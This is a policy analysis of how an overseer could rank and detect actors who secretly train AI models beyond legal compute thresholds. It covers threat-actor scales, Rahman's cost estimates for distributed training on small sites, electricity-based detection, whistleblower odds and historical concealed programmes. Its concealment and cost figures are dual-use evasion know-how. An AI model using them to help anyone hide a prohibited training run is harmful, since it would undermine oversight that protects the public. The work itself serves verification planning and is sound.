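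How much this matters depends on what the scale is for. RAND's framework is used to estimate what security a developer would probably need to protect an insight against a certain class of attacker. An overseer could similarly plan for a hypothetical evader with 1,000 chips at ten sites, without knowing whether one exists. But to decide which companies or countries to inspect first, it has to place them on the scale using information it can get.

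### STIX: separate grades for skill and resources

Some existing schemes come closer to what an overseer needs because they record skill and resources separately. Version 2.1 of STIX, a format for sharing threat information, has one list for an attacker's sophistication and another for its resource level. OASIS (2025), the standards body that maintains STIX, separates the two because a brilliant attacker may have very few resources, and one with minimal skill may have the resources of an organised crime ring.

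The resource list has six values. An "individual" acts alone. A "club" is a lasting group of volunteers, and a "contest" is a short-lived, perhaps anonymous, group that breaks up once it achieves its goal. A "team" has a leader and a formal structure. An "organization" is larger and usually works in several regions, and a "government" has the resources of a state.

With a similar division, an overseer could record that the cloud company has a great deal of compute but no experience of hiding it, and that a smuggling ring has little compute but a lot of experience hiding it. It would not have to convert smuggling experience into an equivalent number of chips. The lists are also open to new values, so an overseer could add grades defined in H100-equivalents and still exchange records in the standard format. STIX also has a list of motives, which OASIS includes because motive affects how intensely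 and persistently an attacker behaves. Recording motive would help an overseer distinguish a company avoiding the cost of compliance from a state that considers a secret model vital to its security.

The main problem is that the existing resource values describe types of organisation rather than amounts of resources. A start-up with 50 chips and a technology company with a million could both be an "organization". "Government" covers small states with no data centres as well as the United States and China. For compute oversight, these differences matter more than whether the evader has a formal leader.

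Skill and resources are not fully separate in STIX either. The second-highest grade of sophistication, "innovator", typically describes well-funded professionals working in teams. The highest, "strategic", is only for state actors, so a lone attacker could not reach it, however skilled. These two definitions closely follow the wording of the Defense Science Board's Tiers IV and V, so they also rank attackers by their ability to find or create vulnerabilities. STIX has no separate list for concealment. The nearest equivalent, operational security (keeping one's own activities secret), appears only in the descriptions of some skill grades. Someone who is excellent at hiding a data centre but cannot hack would get a low grade.

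### The Sandia matrix: stealth as a measure

Sandia's scheme treats secrecy as a separate attribute. Duggan, Thomas and colleagues (2007) wrote *Categorizing Threat* so that intelligence agencies could warn power companies about dangerous groups without naming them or revealing classified information. It defines eight generic profiles, covering both cyber and physical attacks, with Level 1 as the most dangerous.

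| Level | Technical staff | Preparation time (up to) | Stealth | Intensity | Access | Cyber knowledge | Physical knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hundreds | Decades | High | High | High | High | High |
| 2 | Tens of tens | Decades | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| 3 | Tens of tens | Years | High | High | Medium | High | Medium |
| 4 | Tens | Months | High | Medium | Medium | High | Medium |
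| 5 | Tens | Months | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| 6 | One to a few | Months | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| 7 | Tens | Years | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| 8 | One to a few | Weeks | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Intensity means how determined a group is and what it will risk. Access is its ability to place a member inside a restricted system. "Tens of tens" means several small groups with limited communication with one another.

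Duggan and colleagues define stealth as the ability to maintain the necessary secrecy throughout the pursuit of a goal, including secrecy about the group's structure and internal operations. An evader of compute oversight needs something close to this. The matrix also covers how a group organises its staff, which affects how many people could reveal the whole operation.

They also recognise that a group that buys expertise or access from outsiders may become more capable but easier to detect, since the outsiders might expose it. Similarly, buying more chips would let an evader do a larger run but may involve more suppliers and leave more records. RAND's scale does not capture this trade-off, because each level includes everything the levels below it can do.

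Funding does not affect a group's level in the Sandia matrix. Duggan and colleagues treat it, like equipment, as a "multiplier" that can strengthen or weaken other attributes, partly because the value of money changes over time and is hard to translate into capability. An evader with 100 chips and one with 100,000 could both be at Level 4. This may be acceptable for attacks on power stations, where a few skilled people can do great damage with cheap tools, but the matrix omits the most important measure for compute. Money is also easier to translate into capability for compute, because chips have a market price and a known speed.

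Adding a column for chips would be simple, but someone would then have to decide how it should affect the ranking. The existing matrix offers little guidance because the attributes that distinguish one level from the next vary. Level 7 has more time and staff than Level 6, Level 5 is more intense than Level 4, and Level 3 has more cyber knowledge than Level 2. Duggan and colleagues relied on professional judgement and gave no formula for weighing one attribute against another. The matrix includes eight of the 3,888 possible combinations of attributes, and users are supposed to choose the most similar profile for any group that matches none of them.

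The attributes are also less independent than the paper claims. It states that there are no inherent dependencies between any two, but also that groups with more technical staff will necessarily have greater intensity, knowledge and access. The second statement also conflicts with Level 7, which has more staff than Level 6 but less knowledge.

One of Duggan and colleagues' case studies shows how difficult it is to measure stealth. In 2007, after Estonia moved a Soviet war memorial, attackers flooded the websites of its government, banks and newspapers with traffic. The researchers judged that a high-level threat, in Levels 1 to 3, could have been responsible. They assumed high stealth because the attacks had worked against many well-protected targets. But Estonia had not been able to attribute the attacks to another state, and the researchers acknowledged that they would have to redo the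 analysis if several separate groups were involved. The same evidence could have come from one secretive organisation or a loose crowd. An overseer who finds no hidden data centres is even less certain what that means, because there may be none.

### Acquisition path analysis: routes instead of actors

Nuclear inspection resembles compute oversight more closely than hacking does, because inspectors look for things that a state has hidden. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not use civilian nuclear material for weapons. It examines the routes by which each state could obtain weapons-usable material, rather than ranking states by their ability to cheat. The IAEA (2014) set out this method, called acquisition path analysis, in a document for its governing board.

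Analysts begin with a state's nuclear facilities and technical capabilities. They identify each technically plausible path to weapons-usable material, divide it into steps and set an objective for detecting each step. Suppose a state has declared a uranium conversion plant and a research reactor. It could divert uranium from the plant, make it into targets at a secret facility, irradiate the targets in the reactor to produce plutonium, and separate the plutonium at another secret facility. Inspectors would aim to detect each of these four steps.

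For states that have agreed to safeguards on all their nuclear material, every such objective serves one of three general aims. Each aim has a plausible counterpart under a treaty requiring states to register their chips.

| IAEA aim | Counterpart for compute |
|---|---|
| Detect diversion of declared material from declared facilities | Detect the removal of registered chips from registered data centres |
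| Detect undeclared production or processing at declared facilities | Detect undeclared training at registered data centres |
| Detect undeclared material or activities anywhere in the state | Detect unregistered chips and data centres |

The first benefit for an overseer is that several weak checks can combine into a stronger one. The IAEA's older inspection criteria classed a 20% probability of detection as low, 50% as medium and 90% as high. If a path has four steps and inspectors have a 20% chance of detecting each, they have a 59% chance of detecting at least one. This assumes the chances are independent, which may be optimistic, because a state that can hide one step well can probably hide others. Vincze, Mesojedec and colleagues describe Pathfinder, a software tool that helps the IAEA do this analysis consistently. It sets performance targets for detecting the individual steps so that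 inspectors cover each path well enough overall.

Path analysis also shows how quickly inspectors need to detect a breach. The older criteria set a goal of one month for detecting the diversion of unirradiated material that a state could use directly in a weapon, three months for such material if it was irradiated, and a year for material needing further conversion. For compute, the deadline would depend on the number of chips. A state that diverted 800 H100s would need about 29 days to perform 10^24 FLOP at half their rated speed, so monthly inspections might be barely frequent enough. With 10,000, it would need only 2.3 days.

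The IAEA excludes judgements about whether a state intends to follow any path. This could make the method more acceptable in a treaty between rivals, since neither would have to accept being ranked as a likely cheat. The plausible paths still depend on what each state can do. The method also keeps inspectors focused on their objectives. The IAEA found that its earlier criteria, which listed activities for each type of facility, had led staff to concentrate on completing the activities instead of meeting the objectives. An overseer who adopted a fixed package of checks for each level of evader could make the same mistake.

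The strongest objection is that a path to prohibited training may have only one step. A state with a power reactor may lack the specialised facilities needed to separate plutonium, but an operator with a large registered data centre can start a prohibited run by changing only the software. Every country with a large cloud industry would have this short path, so the analysis would not help much in choosing between them. Inspectors would need to know what the chips were doing as well as where they were.

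The method is more promising for unregistered compute, where an evader has to obtain chips, house them, power them and run them for long enough. But it depends on a baseline of declared chips, which does not yet exist. States under full IAEA safeguards must declare all their nuclear material, while the European and Californian laws require no register of chips. The analysis would also have to estimate how many chips each kind of actor could afford, since a path that is easy for a government may be far too expensive for a criminal group.

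## Compute and money: what each attacker budget would buy

Knowing that an evader has $10 million is of little use to an overseer without an estimate of how large a hidden run the money would buy. Rahman published such estimates in May 2026 for every threshold in the current laws and the draft treaty. With them, an overseer can compare the cost of reaching each threshold with the budgets RAND attached to its five levels.

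### The cost of training on small sites

Rahman models a well-funded developer who wants to train a large model without registering any hardware under the draft treaty of Scher and colleagues, so each site can hold at most 16 H100-equivalents. The sites exchange updates at 100 megabits per second, and the developer has up to 740 days. The analysis covers only the initial training run, which needs more compute and communication than later fine-tuning. Its costs exclude the risk of getting caught.

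The two-year limit comes from a formula for the longest run worth attempting:

T = 1 / (g_H + g_S + g_I),

with T in years. Each g is a yearly rate of growth: g_H for the computing power that a dollar buys, g_S for the efficiency of software and g_I for spending on AI. When these grow quickly, a rival who starts later with better chips, better algorithms and more money will overtake a slow run. At current rates, the formula gives only 4.5 months. Rahman assumes that a treaty would slow growth to 6% a year for hardware, 50% for software and 3% for spending. In continuous terms these are 0.058, 0.405 and 0.030, which add up to 0.493 and give a limit of 2.03 years.

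For each target, a simulator searches for the cheapest hardware that would reach it. It multiplies the price of the chips by 1.64 to cover the rest of the servers, then by 1.23 to cover joining the servers into a cluster. An H100 priced at $25,000 therefore costs about $50,000 installed, and a GH200, a related Nvidia chip with more memory, costs about $56,000.

| Compute target (FLOP) | Comparable model | Sites | Chips | Hardware cost |
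|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | | 2 | 32 H100s | $1.6 million |
| 3.3 × 10^24 | DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 112 GH200s | $6.3 million |
| 10^25 | | 34 | 544 GH200s | $30.7 million |
| 2.1 × 10^25 | GPT-4 | 101 | 1,616 GH200s | $91.3 million |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | Llama 3.1-405B | 625 | 31,250 A100s | $441 million |
| 6.6 × 10^25 | GPT-5 | 2,880 | 46,080 H100s | $2.3 billion |
| 10^26 | | 4,706 | 75,296 H100s | $3.8 billion |

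The totals for GPT-4 and GPT-5 are third-party estimates because OpenAI has not published its own. The run the size of Llama 3.1-405B needs so many chips because it uses A100s, which are older and cost about $14,000 each installed.

Costs rise much faster than compute. Going from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP multiplies the cost by 19, and going from 10^25 to 10^26 multiplies it by 124. These costs already account for the network wasting more computing as the number of sites grows.

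Much of the money therefore pays for keeping the sites small. Rahman estimates that at 100 megabits per second, a distributed run of 10^25 FLOP costs about three times as much as one on a single cluster, which implies a single-cluster cost of about $10 million. If that cost grows in proportion to compute, a run of 10^26 FLOP on a single cluster would cost about $100 million. Spreading it over 4,706 small sites would cost about 38 times as much.

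Distance alone adds much less to the cost. NVIDIA trained its 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4 model across two data centres about 1,000 kilometres apart, with roughly 1,500 chips in each, and kept more than 96% of the speed of a single site. A developer who could hide two large buildings would avoid most of the extra cost in Rahman's table.

The estimates are also sensitive to link speed. The 10^25 FLOP run would cost $12.9 million at 1 gigabit per second, $119 million at 30 megabits per second, and $2.8 billion at 10 megabits per second.

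### What the RAND budgets would buy

The next table applies Rahman's prices to the budget ceilings that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint. It assumes each attacker spends its whole budget on hardware. The largest runs for OC4 and OC5 are approximate because they are interpolated between rows of Rahman's table.

| Level | Budget ceiling | Installed H100s it would buy | Largest hidden run in two years |
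|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | $1,000 | 0 | Negligible |
| OC2 | $10,000 | 0 | Negligible |
| OC3 | $1 million | 19 | About 8 × 10^23 FLOP |
| OC4 | $10 million | 198 | About 5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| OC5 | $1 billion | 19,800 | About 5 × 10^25 FLOP |

OC1, OC2 and OC3 all fall short of the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, but OC3 comes close. Rahman's $1.6 million network uses two full sites and reaches 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A network just large enough to reach the limit would cost around $1.25 million.

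OC4 exceeds the draft treaty's limit but reaches only about half the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Concealment accounts for most of the gap, since $10 million would buy roughly enough hardware to reach 10^25 FLOP on a single cluster. OC5 exceeds the EU threshold and reaches about half of California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP. OC5's budget is 100 times OC4's but buys only about ten times as much compute.

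These results depend on having two years, but RAND gives an OC4 team one year. Halving the time at least doubles the number of chips needed, so a one-year run would cost at least $2.5 million for 10^24 FLOP and at least $61 million for 10^25. OC4 could still afford the smaller run, even if it had to finish in six months, which would cost between $5 million and $8 million.

Rahman claims that the networks in his table would far exceed the thresholds even in six months, but this is hard to reconcile with the table. A network that needs 740 days to reach 10^25 FLOP would be only about a quarter done after six months. Finishing in that time would take at least four times as much hardware, costing more than $120 million. OC5 could afford this, so the comparison with RAND's levels does not change, but the evader would have many more sites to hide.

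### Cut points that follow the thresholds

RAND's lowest three levels can be treated as one here, because none of their budgets would cover a run that any of the rules would restrict. The costs of reaching the EU and Californian thresholds both fall between $10 million and $4 billion, a range in which RAND has only one boundary, at $1 billion. A group with $20 million and a company with $900 million would both be in OC5 by budget, although only the company could reach the EU threshold. RAND has no level above OC5 for an actor who could afford a hidden run of 10^26 FLOP.

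A scale for compute should instead divide budgets where they begin to pay for something that an overseer cares about. Rahman's estimates suggest four cut points:

| Hardware budget | Largest hidden run | RAND ceilings in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Under $1.6 million | Below 10^24 FLOP | OC1, OC2, OC3 |
| $1.6 million to $31 million | 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP | OC4 |
| $31 million to $441 million | 10^25 to 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | None |
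| $441 million to $3.8 billion | 3.8 × 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP | OC5 |
| Over $3.8 billion | Above 10^26 FLOP | None |

The cut points at $1.6 million, $31 million and $3.8 billion correspond to existing or proposed rules. The one at $441 million does not, and is harder to justify. It splits a range in which costs vary more than a hundredfold, at a point where the evader needs more than 600 sites. Rahman thinks investigators could easily detect purchases this large by private buyers in a market economy. If so, an overseer would look mainly for states above this cut point, and for both states and companies below it.

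The revised draft treaty also limits memory, which would move the second cut point because 16 GH200s exceed the new limit. Rahman estimates that an evader complying with that limit would pay roughly 50% more for a 10^25 FLOP run, or about $46 million. The price of a 10^24 FLOP run would not change, because 16 H100s are exactly at the limit.

A more serious complication is that Rahman measures compute differently from the laws. He treats a network as reaching 10^25 FLOP when its result matches what a single cluster would achieve with 10^25 FLOP. The legal thresholds apply to the operations used in training, including those that the network wastes. By Rahman's efficiency figures, the $30.7 million network performs about 2.7 × 10^25 operations, so it would cross the EU threshold about nine months into its two-year run. The $441 million network performs about 2.5 × 10^26, well above California's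 threshold.

Counted this way, each million dollars buys roughly 10^24 operations at the cheaper end of the table. An OC3 budget would then reach almost exactly the draft treaty's limit, an OC4 budget would reach almost exactly the EU threshold, and an OC5 budget would go well past California's. A prosecutor would need these figures to show that a developer had broken the law. Equivalents are more useful for ranking evaders by the models they could produce, which the thresholds are meant to represent, so the proposed cut points use equivalents.

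Even equivalents may overstate what an evader gets. Small sites can hold only models of limited size, and the largest networks would train them on far more data than is efficient. Rahman estimates that the $3.8 billion network would produce a model no better than one of optimal size trained on a single cluster with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. He considers this adjustment too harsh when the excess data is modest, because developers often prefer a smaller model that is cheaper to use. But the $3.8 billion network would use 51 times the efficient amount of data, which weakens his conclusion that distributed training could match current frontier models.

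### Staff, chips and equipment already paid for

Equal budgets can also pay for different things. The 10^25 FLOP run uses 544 chips at about $56,000 each, while most of OC4's $100,000 per person would go on a year's pay, leaving little for hardware.

An evader would therefore need to hire fewer people, and two or seven small sites do not require 100 specialists. If ten people each cost $100,000 a year, a two-year project would spend $2 million on them and have $8 million left, still enough for a run of more than 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At OC5, paying 1,000 people at the same rate for two years would take $200 million and leave $800 million, enough for the run the size of Llama 3.1-405B.

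Electricity would add just under $1 million, or about 3% of the price of the hardware. This assumes that each chip draws about a kilowatt, including cooling, so that the 544 chips use about 9.7 gigawatt-hours over 740 days, at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. The evader could also recover part of the hardware cost by selling the chips afterwards, whereas a hacking team cannot recover its spending on staff time.

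The costs are very different for someone who already owns chips. Suppose a cloud company has 5,000 H100s in an ordinary data centre and uses them for an undeclared run of 10^25 FLOP, which takes 47 days at half their rated speed. The hardware would cost about $250 million to buy, but the company has already paid for it. The electricity would cost about $560,000. If it could otherwise have rented out the chips at $2 an hour each, it would also lose about $11 million in revenue.

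The same run could therefore count as a $250 million operation, an $11 million operation or one that costs less than OC3's ceiling. The gap between these figures resembles the one RAND notes for states that already have hacking tools, but a state can use a hacking tool against several targets at once, whereas chips training a secret model cannot do paid work at the same time.

An overseer should therefore place actors by what their chips would cost to replace, plus the money they could spend on more. The cloud company would then fall in the $31 million to $441 million range, even if its undeclared run cost it almost nothing in cash. The site limit would not raise its costs either, because the European and Californian rules would not force it to split its data centre.

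Access to existing chips also matters for the insiders whom RAND places in OC3. An employee with no budget who can use an employer's 10,000 H100s could exceed the draft treaty's limit within days, while an outside group with $1 million could not exceed it at all.

Developers can also receive compute as a donation, so their spending may not show how much they use. Open Athena (2026) announced an openly documented run in *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched*, using compute given by the foundation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife Lori. The model uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters for each token and was due to train on 18 trillion tokens by 1 December. Counting only the active parameters, the formula C = 6ND gives about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is above the draft treaty's limit. The project's own spending on chips would reveal little about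 the size of the run.

### How the cut points move

Chip performance per dollar currently improves about 1.37-fold each year, according to the figure that Rahman uses. At that rate, the price of a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP would fall from $30.7 million to $10 million in about 3.6 years:

ln(30.7 / 10) / ln(1.37) ≈ 3.6.

OC4 would therefore pass the EU threshold around the end of 2029 on an unchanged budget. OC3 would reach the draft treaty's limit in about a year and a half, and OC5 California's threshold in a little over four years. By late 2030, each tier's budget ceiling would cover a run at its respective threshold, though this match would be a temporary coincidence of prices.

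A treaty might slow this decline in prices considerably. Rahman's two-year time limit assumes that hardware improves by only 6% a year, and at that rate the price of the 10^25 run would take about 19 years to fall to $10 million. The fast decline in prices is therefore inconsistent with the two-year limit. Under current growth, a developer who wanted a competitive model would have to finish in about 4.5 months, which would require at least five times as many chips, but one who wanted only to cross the threshold could still take two years.

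If algorithms improve threefold a year, they and cheaper hardware together lower the cost of a given capability about fourfold a year. Better algorithms do not change the price of 10^25 FLOP, but if an overseer lowered a threshold each year to keep up with them, the price of exceeding it could fall from $30.7 million to $10 million in less than ten months.

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) explains why cheaper training does not make all developers equal. An "access effect" lets more actors reach a given capability, while a "performance effect" lets everyone do more with the same money. Its example is GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in cloud compute to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic claimed to match that performance for a tenth of the price. Large investors meanwhile moved on to more capable models.

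Their model assumes that investment stays constant and that everyone has access to the same improvements. A secret project might not have that access, since it would be cut off from some suppliers and collaborators. But if the model is roughly right, actors' ranking by compute could stay the same for years while each became able to cross a higher threshold. An overseer who defined ranges by fixed dollar amounts would then place too many dangerous actors in the lowest range. It would be better to define the ranges by FLOP and recalculate their prices every year.

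### How far distributed runs have got

Rahman's estimates for the higher thresholds go far beyond what anyone has demonstrated. The largest run of this kind he cites is Covenant-72B, in which participants on the internet joined and left freely while training a 72-billion-parameter model (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, *Covenant-72B*, 2026). About 20 took part, each with eight Nvidia B200 chips, according to the newsletter *ImportAI 449* (2026).

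| Distributed run | Parameters | Tokens | Compute (6ND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | 2.6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Psyche Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP |

Covenant-72B used about half the training compute that would break the draft treaty's limit, a twentieth of the EU threshold and less than 1/200 of California's. Its sites were also slightly too big for Rahman's scenario. At the rated speed he gives for chips of that generation, the eight chips at each site amount to about 18 H100-equivalents, so each participant would have had to register under the draft treaty.

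Covenant-72B performed about as well as Llama-2-70B, which Meta trained in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. It scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, against Llama-2-70B's 65.6%, but did worse on several other tests. Rahman takes this result as support for his simulator. The support is weaker than it appears because the two models used different data and training methods, as Lidin and colleagues acknowledge. Llama-2 also dates from 2023. According to *ImportAI 449*, Covenant-72B would have pleased users in 2023 or 2024 but looks old-fashioned in 2026.

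Runs published since May add more evidence about small sites than about scale. *Agora* (2026), from Pluralis Research, describes how 330 contributors, most of them using consumer graphics cards, trained Pluralis-8B over 40 days. The run achieved 63% of the efficiency of a central H100 cluster. It used many more sites than the 34 in Rahman's plan for 10^25 FLOP, but did less than 1/300 of the computation. The network that produced Covenant-72B then moved to a smaller model. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* describes a 70-day competition between June and August in which participants repeatedly improved a 10-billion-parameter model.

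Cruz's *Orion-100B* reports an early run of a newer model that is larger than Covenant-72B, with 100 billion parameters. The model was split across single A100s in different parts of the world and ran at about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data centre. Training compute also depends on how many tokens a model processes. This one would have to process about 800 billion to match Covenant-72B's compute and 1.7 trillion to reach the draft treaty's limit.

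All of these projects operated openly, so they show what the training methods can do but not whether anyone could use them in secret. Their funding is also small compared with the budgets in the upper half of the scale. Kryś and colleagues estimated in mid-2025 that the leading start-ups in decentralised training had raised a total of about $145 million, of which the best-funded company had raised about $50 million. The shortage of larger runs may therefore reflect a lack of money or motive as much as a technical barrier.

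The simulator relies on even smaller experiments. Rahman fitted its main efficiency factors to runs that trained at most 16 copies of a model with at most 16 billion parameters, while the plan for 10^26 FLOP involves more than 2,000 copies of a model with 180 billion. He thinks the conclusion that distributed runs can cross the thresholds is robust, but that the figures above 10^26 FLOP are substantially uncertain. More cautious assumptions about splitting a model between sites reduce the quality-adjusted compute from 2,000 sites by about half.

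Some of the errors may cancel out. Rahman favours the evader by assuming that it has enough good training data, which at the largest scales means tens of trillions of words or word pieces without repetition. But he may overestimate the wasted compute, since his estimates are higher than a simple extrapolation by the research group Epoch AI. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* notes that going from one site to eight wastes about a third of the compute, and that if this pattern continued, 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single cluster. By the same rule, 34 sites would need twice as much, while Rahman's figures imply 2.7 times as much.

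On RAND's budgets, OC4 could still afford 10^24 FLOP if it cost six times Rahman's estimate, and OC5 could still afford 10^25 FLOP if it cost 30 times his estimate. The findings about what they cannot afford are more sensitive to error. If 10^25 FLOP cost a third of his estimate, OC4 would almost reach the EU threshold, and if 10^26 FLOP cost a quarter of his estimate, OC5 would reach California's. Faster links between the sites would be enough to remove most of OC4's shortfall.

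## Concealment: what exposes a hidden training operation

An evader that can pay for a large hidden run still has to finish it before anyone finds out. Whether it can do so depends on concealment, its ability to keep the chance of detection acceptably low for as long as the operation lasts. How much risk is acceptable depends on what the evader stands to gain and lose. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses a rule from the theory of arms inspection, under which a rational actor evades only if

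P(caught) < gain / (gain + penalty).

Suppose a company expects to gain $100 million from a prohibited run. If the penalty is $1 million, the company will go ahead unless it thinks its chance of getting caught is above 99%. If the penalty is $100 million, a chance above 50% is enough to deter it.

### Footprint, cover and duration

Concealment has three parts: footprint, cover and duration. An operation's footprint consists of the sites, electricity, purchases and staff it needs. Its cover is whatever keeps outsiders from investigating the footprint or gives them an innocent explanation for it. Cover can be commercial, as when a cloud company has ordinary reasons to own thousands of chips, or legal, as when privacy law keeps officials out of a private building. It can also be sovereign, because a state decides who may enter its territory. Duration is how long the cover has to hold.

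Sovereign cover removes some of an overseer's best tools. A regulator working in its own country can use satellites, flyovers and electricity monitoring. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that a foreign overseer can use satellites without permission, but needs access to the country's airspace to fly over it and help from its utilities to monitor electricity use.

A computer intruder also needs stealth but has much less to hide. An intrusion requires no new building, no unusual power supply and few suppliers, and most of the evidence is in the victim's logs and network traffic. Rahman's cheapest plan for a hidden run of 10^25 FLOP involves 544 chips at 34 sites for two years. Landlords, electricians and chip dealers would each see part of that operation, and could find it odd without knowing anything about computer security.

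Purchases also leave records, but incomplete ones. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect that investigators could trace all but roughly a million of the chips, and they treat that number as an approximate upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. This limit is too high to rule out a large hidden training run, since Parshall estimates that about 20,000 H100s in one place could complete 10^27 FLOP, ten times California's threshold, in two years.

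### What electricity use can reveal

Rahman argues that heat and electricity use would not reveal sites below the draft treaty's registration limit. Parshall disagrees, at least for the United States. With cooling, a site with 16 H100s draws about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American households use, which practically rules out an ordinary home.

A training site's electricity load is also unusually steady because the site runs around the clock. Most businesses use much less electricity at night, so their average load is about half their peak. Parshall examined records from 796 buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts and found only six whose average load was typically above 90% of their peak. A utility could therefore pick out a small training site with its own meter and ask someone to visit.

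Utilities have already found hidden loads of this size. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year. Parshall estimates from police seizures that they ran about 4,000 sites at the peak, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts. The utility, BC Hydro, compared the power entering parts of its network with what its customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. This method works best against thieves. If an evader pays for its power, its use doesn't add to the difference between the two measurements, and the utility would have to notice the pattern of use instead.

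Meter data would be inconclusive at some sites. Parshall estimates that about 235,000 American sites use so much electricity that a 16-chip node would account for less than a fifth of the load. Inspectors would have to visit a sample of them. The table gives the number of random inspections needed for a 95% chance of finding at least one hidden site within two years, assuming that every site keeps within the draft treaty's ratio of memory to compute.

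| Training run | Sites with 16 chips | Inspections a year | Sites with 2,048 chips | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 15 | 21,209 | 1 | 329 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 298 | 1,172 | 1 | 329 |
| 10^27 FLOP | 33,838 | 10 | 12 | 77 |

When a training run is spread across small sites, a larger run is easier to find because it occupies more of the places an inspector might visit. Large sites are easier to find because fewer than a thousand places in the US use enough power to hide one. The run at the EU threshold is the hardest to catch. Under less favourable assumptions, catching it would take about 40,000 inspections a year, compared with the roughly 30,000 that the US workplace safety agency carries out.

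Parshall assumes the evader has internet links of 1 gigabit per second, while Rahman assumes 100 megabits per second. As a result, Parshall estimates that a 10^26 FLOP training run needs 298 small sites, and Rahman estimates 4,706. If Rahman's figure is right, about 75 random inspections a year would be enough to expose the operation.

All these figures assume that inspectors recognise a hidden site whenever they visit one, that the meters are trustworthy and that the evader takes its power from the grid. A hostile government could falsify the meter data or generate its own electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers could supply. Parshall's results therefore apply mainly to private evaders in a country whose government is looking for them.

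### The chance that someone talks

Staff can expose an operation deliberately or by accident. A simple model of this risk is

P = 1 − (1 − q)^(nT),

where P is the chance of exposure, q the chance that any one person exposes the operation in a given year, n the number of staff and T the number of years. As an illustration, 100 people working for two years have an 87% chance of exposure if q is 1%, but only 18% if q is 0.1%. These values of q are invented, and the tenfold difference between them shows how much depends on a number that is very hard to measure.

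*On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) tries to measure the yearly chance that each person involved exposes a secret, using a slightly different formula and three scandals that insiders exposed. The estimates range from about 4 in a million, for the US National Security Agency's PRISM surveillance programme, to 2.45 in 10,000, for faulty forensic work at the FBI. At these rates, a secret shared by 100 people would have between a 0.08% and a 4.8% chance of exposure over two years.

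Grimes deliberately chose assumptions that favoured the conspirators. For the FBI case he counted 500 forensic staff, although only 28 examiners did the hair analysis at the centre of the scandal. If only those 28 knew enough to expose it, the same method gives a q of about 0.44%, and the chance of exposure for 100 people over two years rises to 58%. But he could study only secrets that came out, and including those that never did would lower the estimate.

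It is just as hard to say who should count towards n in a hidden training operation. Rahman expects a distributed run to need many people to buy, install and maintain equipment at hundreds or thousands of sites. Parshall's estimate is much lower, because each 16-chip site would need about one hands-on repair a year and one or two technicians could look after 130 sites. At that rate, 4,706 sites would need about 36 to 72 technicians. Electricians, internet suppliers and building staff might also notice the equipment, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) includes local residents among possible whistleblowers. Most of these people would know less than an engineer on the project and would be less likely to realise what they had seen.

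Knowing about wrongdoing does not always lead to prompt exposure, either. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found that at least 90% of the whistleblowers were insiders. At least two-thirds made a first report within a year of discovering the problem, but half of those first reports went to someone inside the organisation. Continuous wrongdoing with a known end lasted a median of three years, longer than the two-year training run. Employers or others retaliated against 57% to 67% of the whistleblowers. The sample contains only well-known cases in which somebody spoke up, so it cannot show what share of people stay silent.

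The model's weakest assumption is that staff act independently. People on the same project have the same managers, hear the same rumours and influence one another. Suppose an overseer thinks it equally likely that a team is loyal, with a q of 0.1%, or discontented, with a q of 1.9%. The chance that a team of 100 is exposed within two years is then 58%, not the 87% the model gives for the average q of 1%. A large loyal team may still keep its secret, and adding discontented people to a discontented team makes little difference once exposure is almost certain.

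A state has more ways than a company to keep q low. It can vet recruits, restrict their travel and imprison those who talk. It can also tell them that the work is legal and vital to national defence, so they see nothing to report. Scher and colleagues expect some pressure towards a higher q, because people working on a banned AI project may fear what it could produce. Such fears would help expose the project only if it had hired people who held them. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests sting operations in which investigators pose as recruiters for a secret project. These could make researchers wary of real offers.

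### Biopreparat and Natanz

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a state can hide a very large operation. In 1973 and 1974, shortly after signing a treaty that banned biological weapons, the Soviet leadership set up Biopreparat, which developed them behind a front of civilian biotechnology. *Nuclear blindness* (Davis, 1999) estimates that Biopreparat had 52 sites and, at its height, at least 50,000 employees. Genuine civilian work never made up much more than 15% of the activity at any site.

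Biopreparat stayed largely hidden for about 15 years, until Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. A second senior official, Kanadjan Alibekov, defected in 1992. Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* credits these defections with revealing the programme's full scale.

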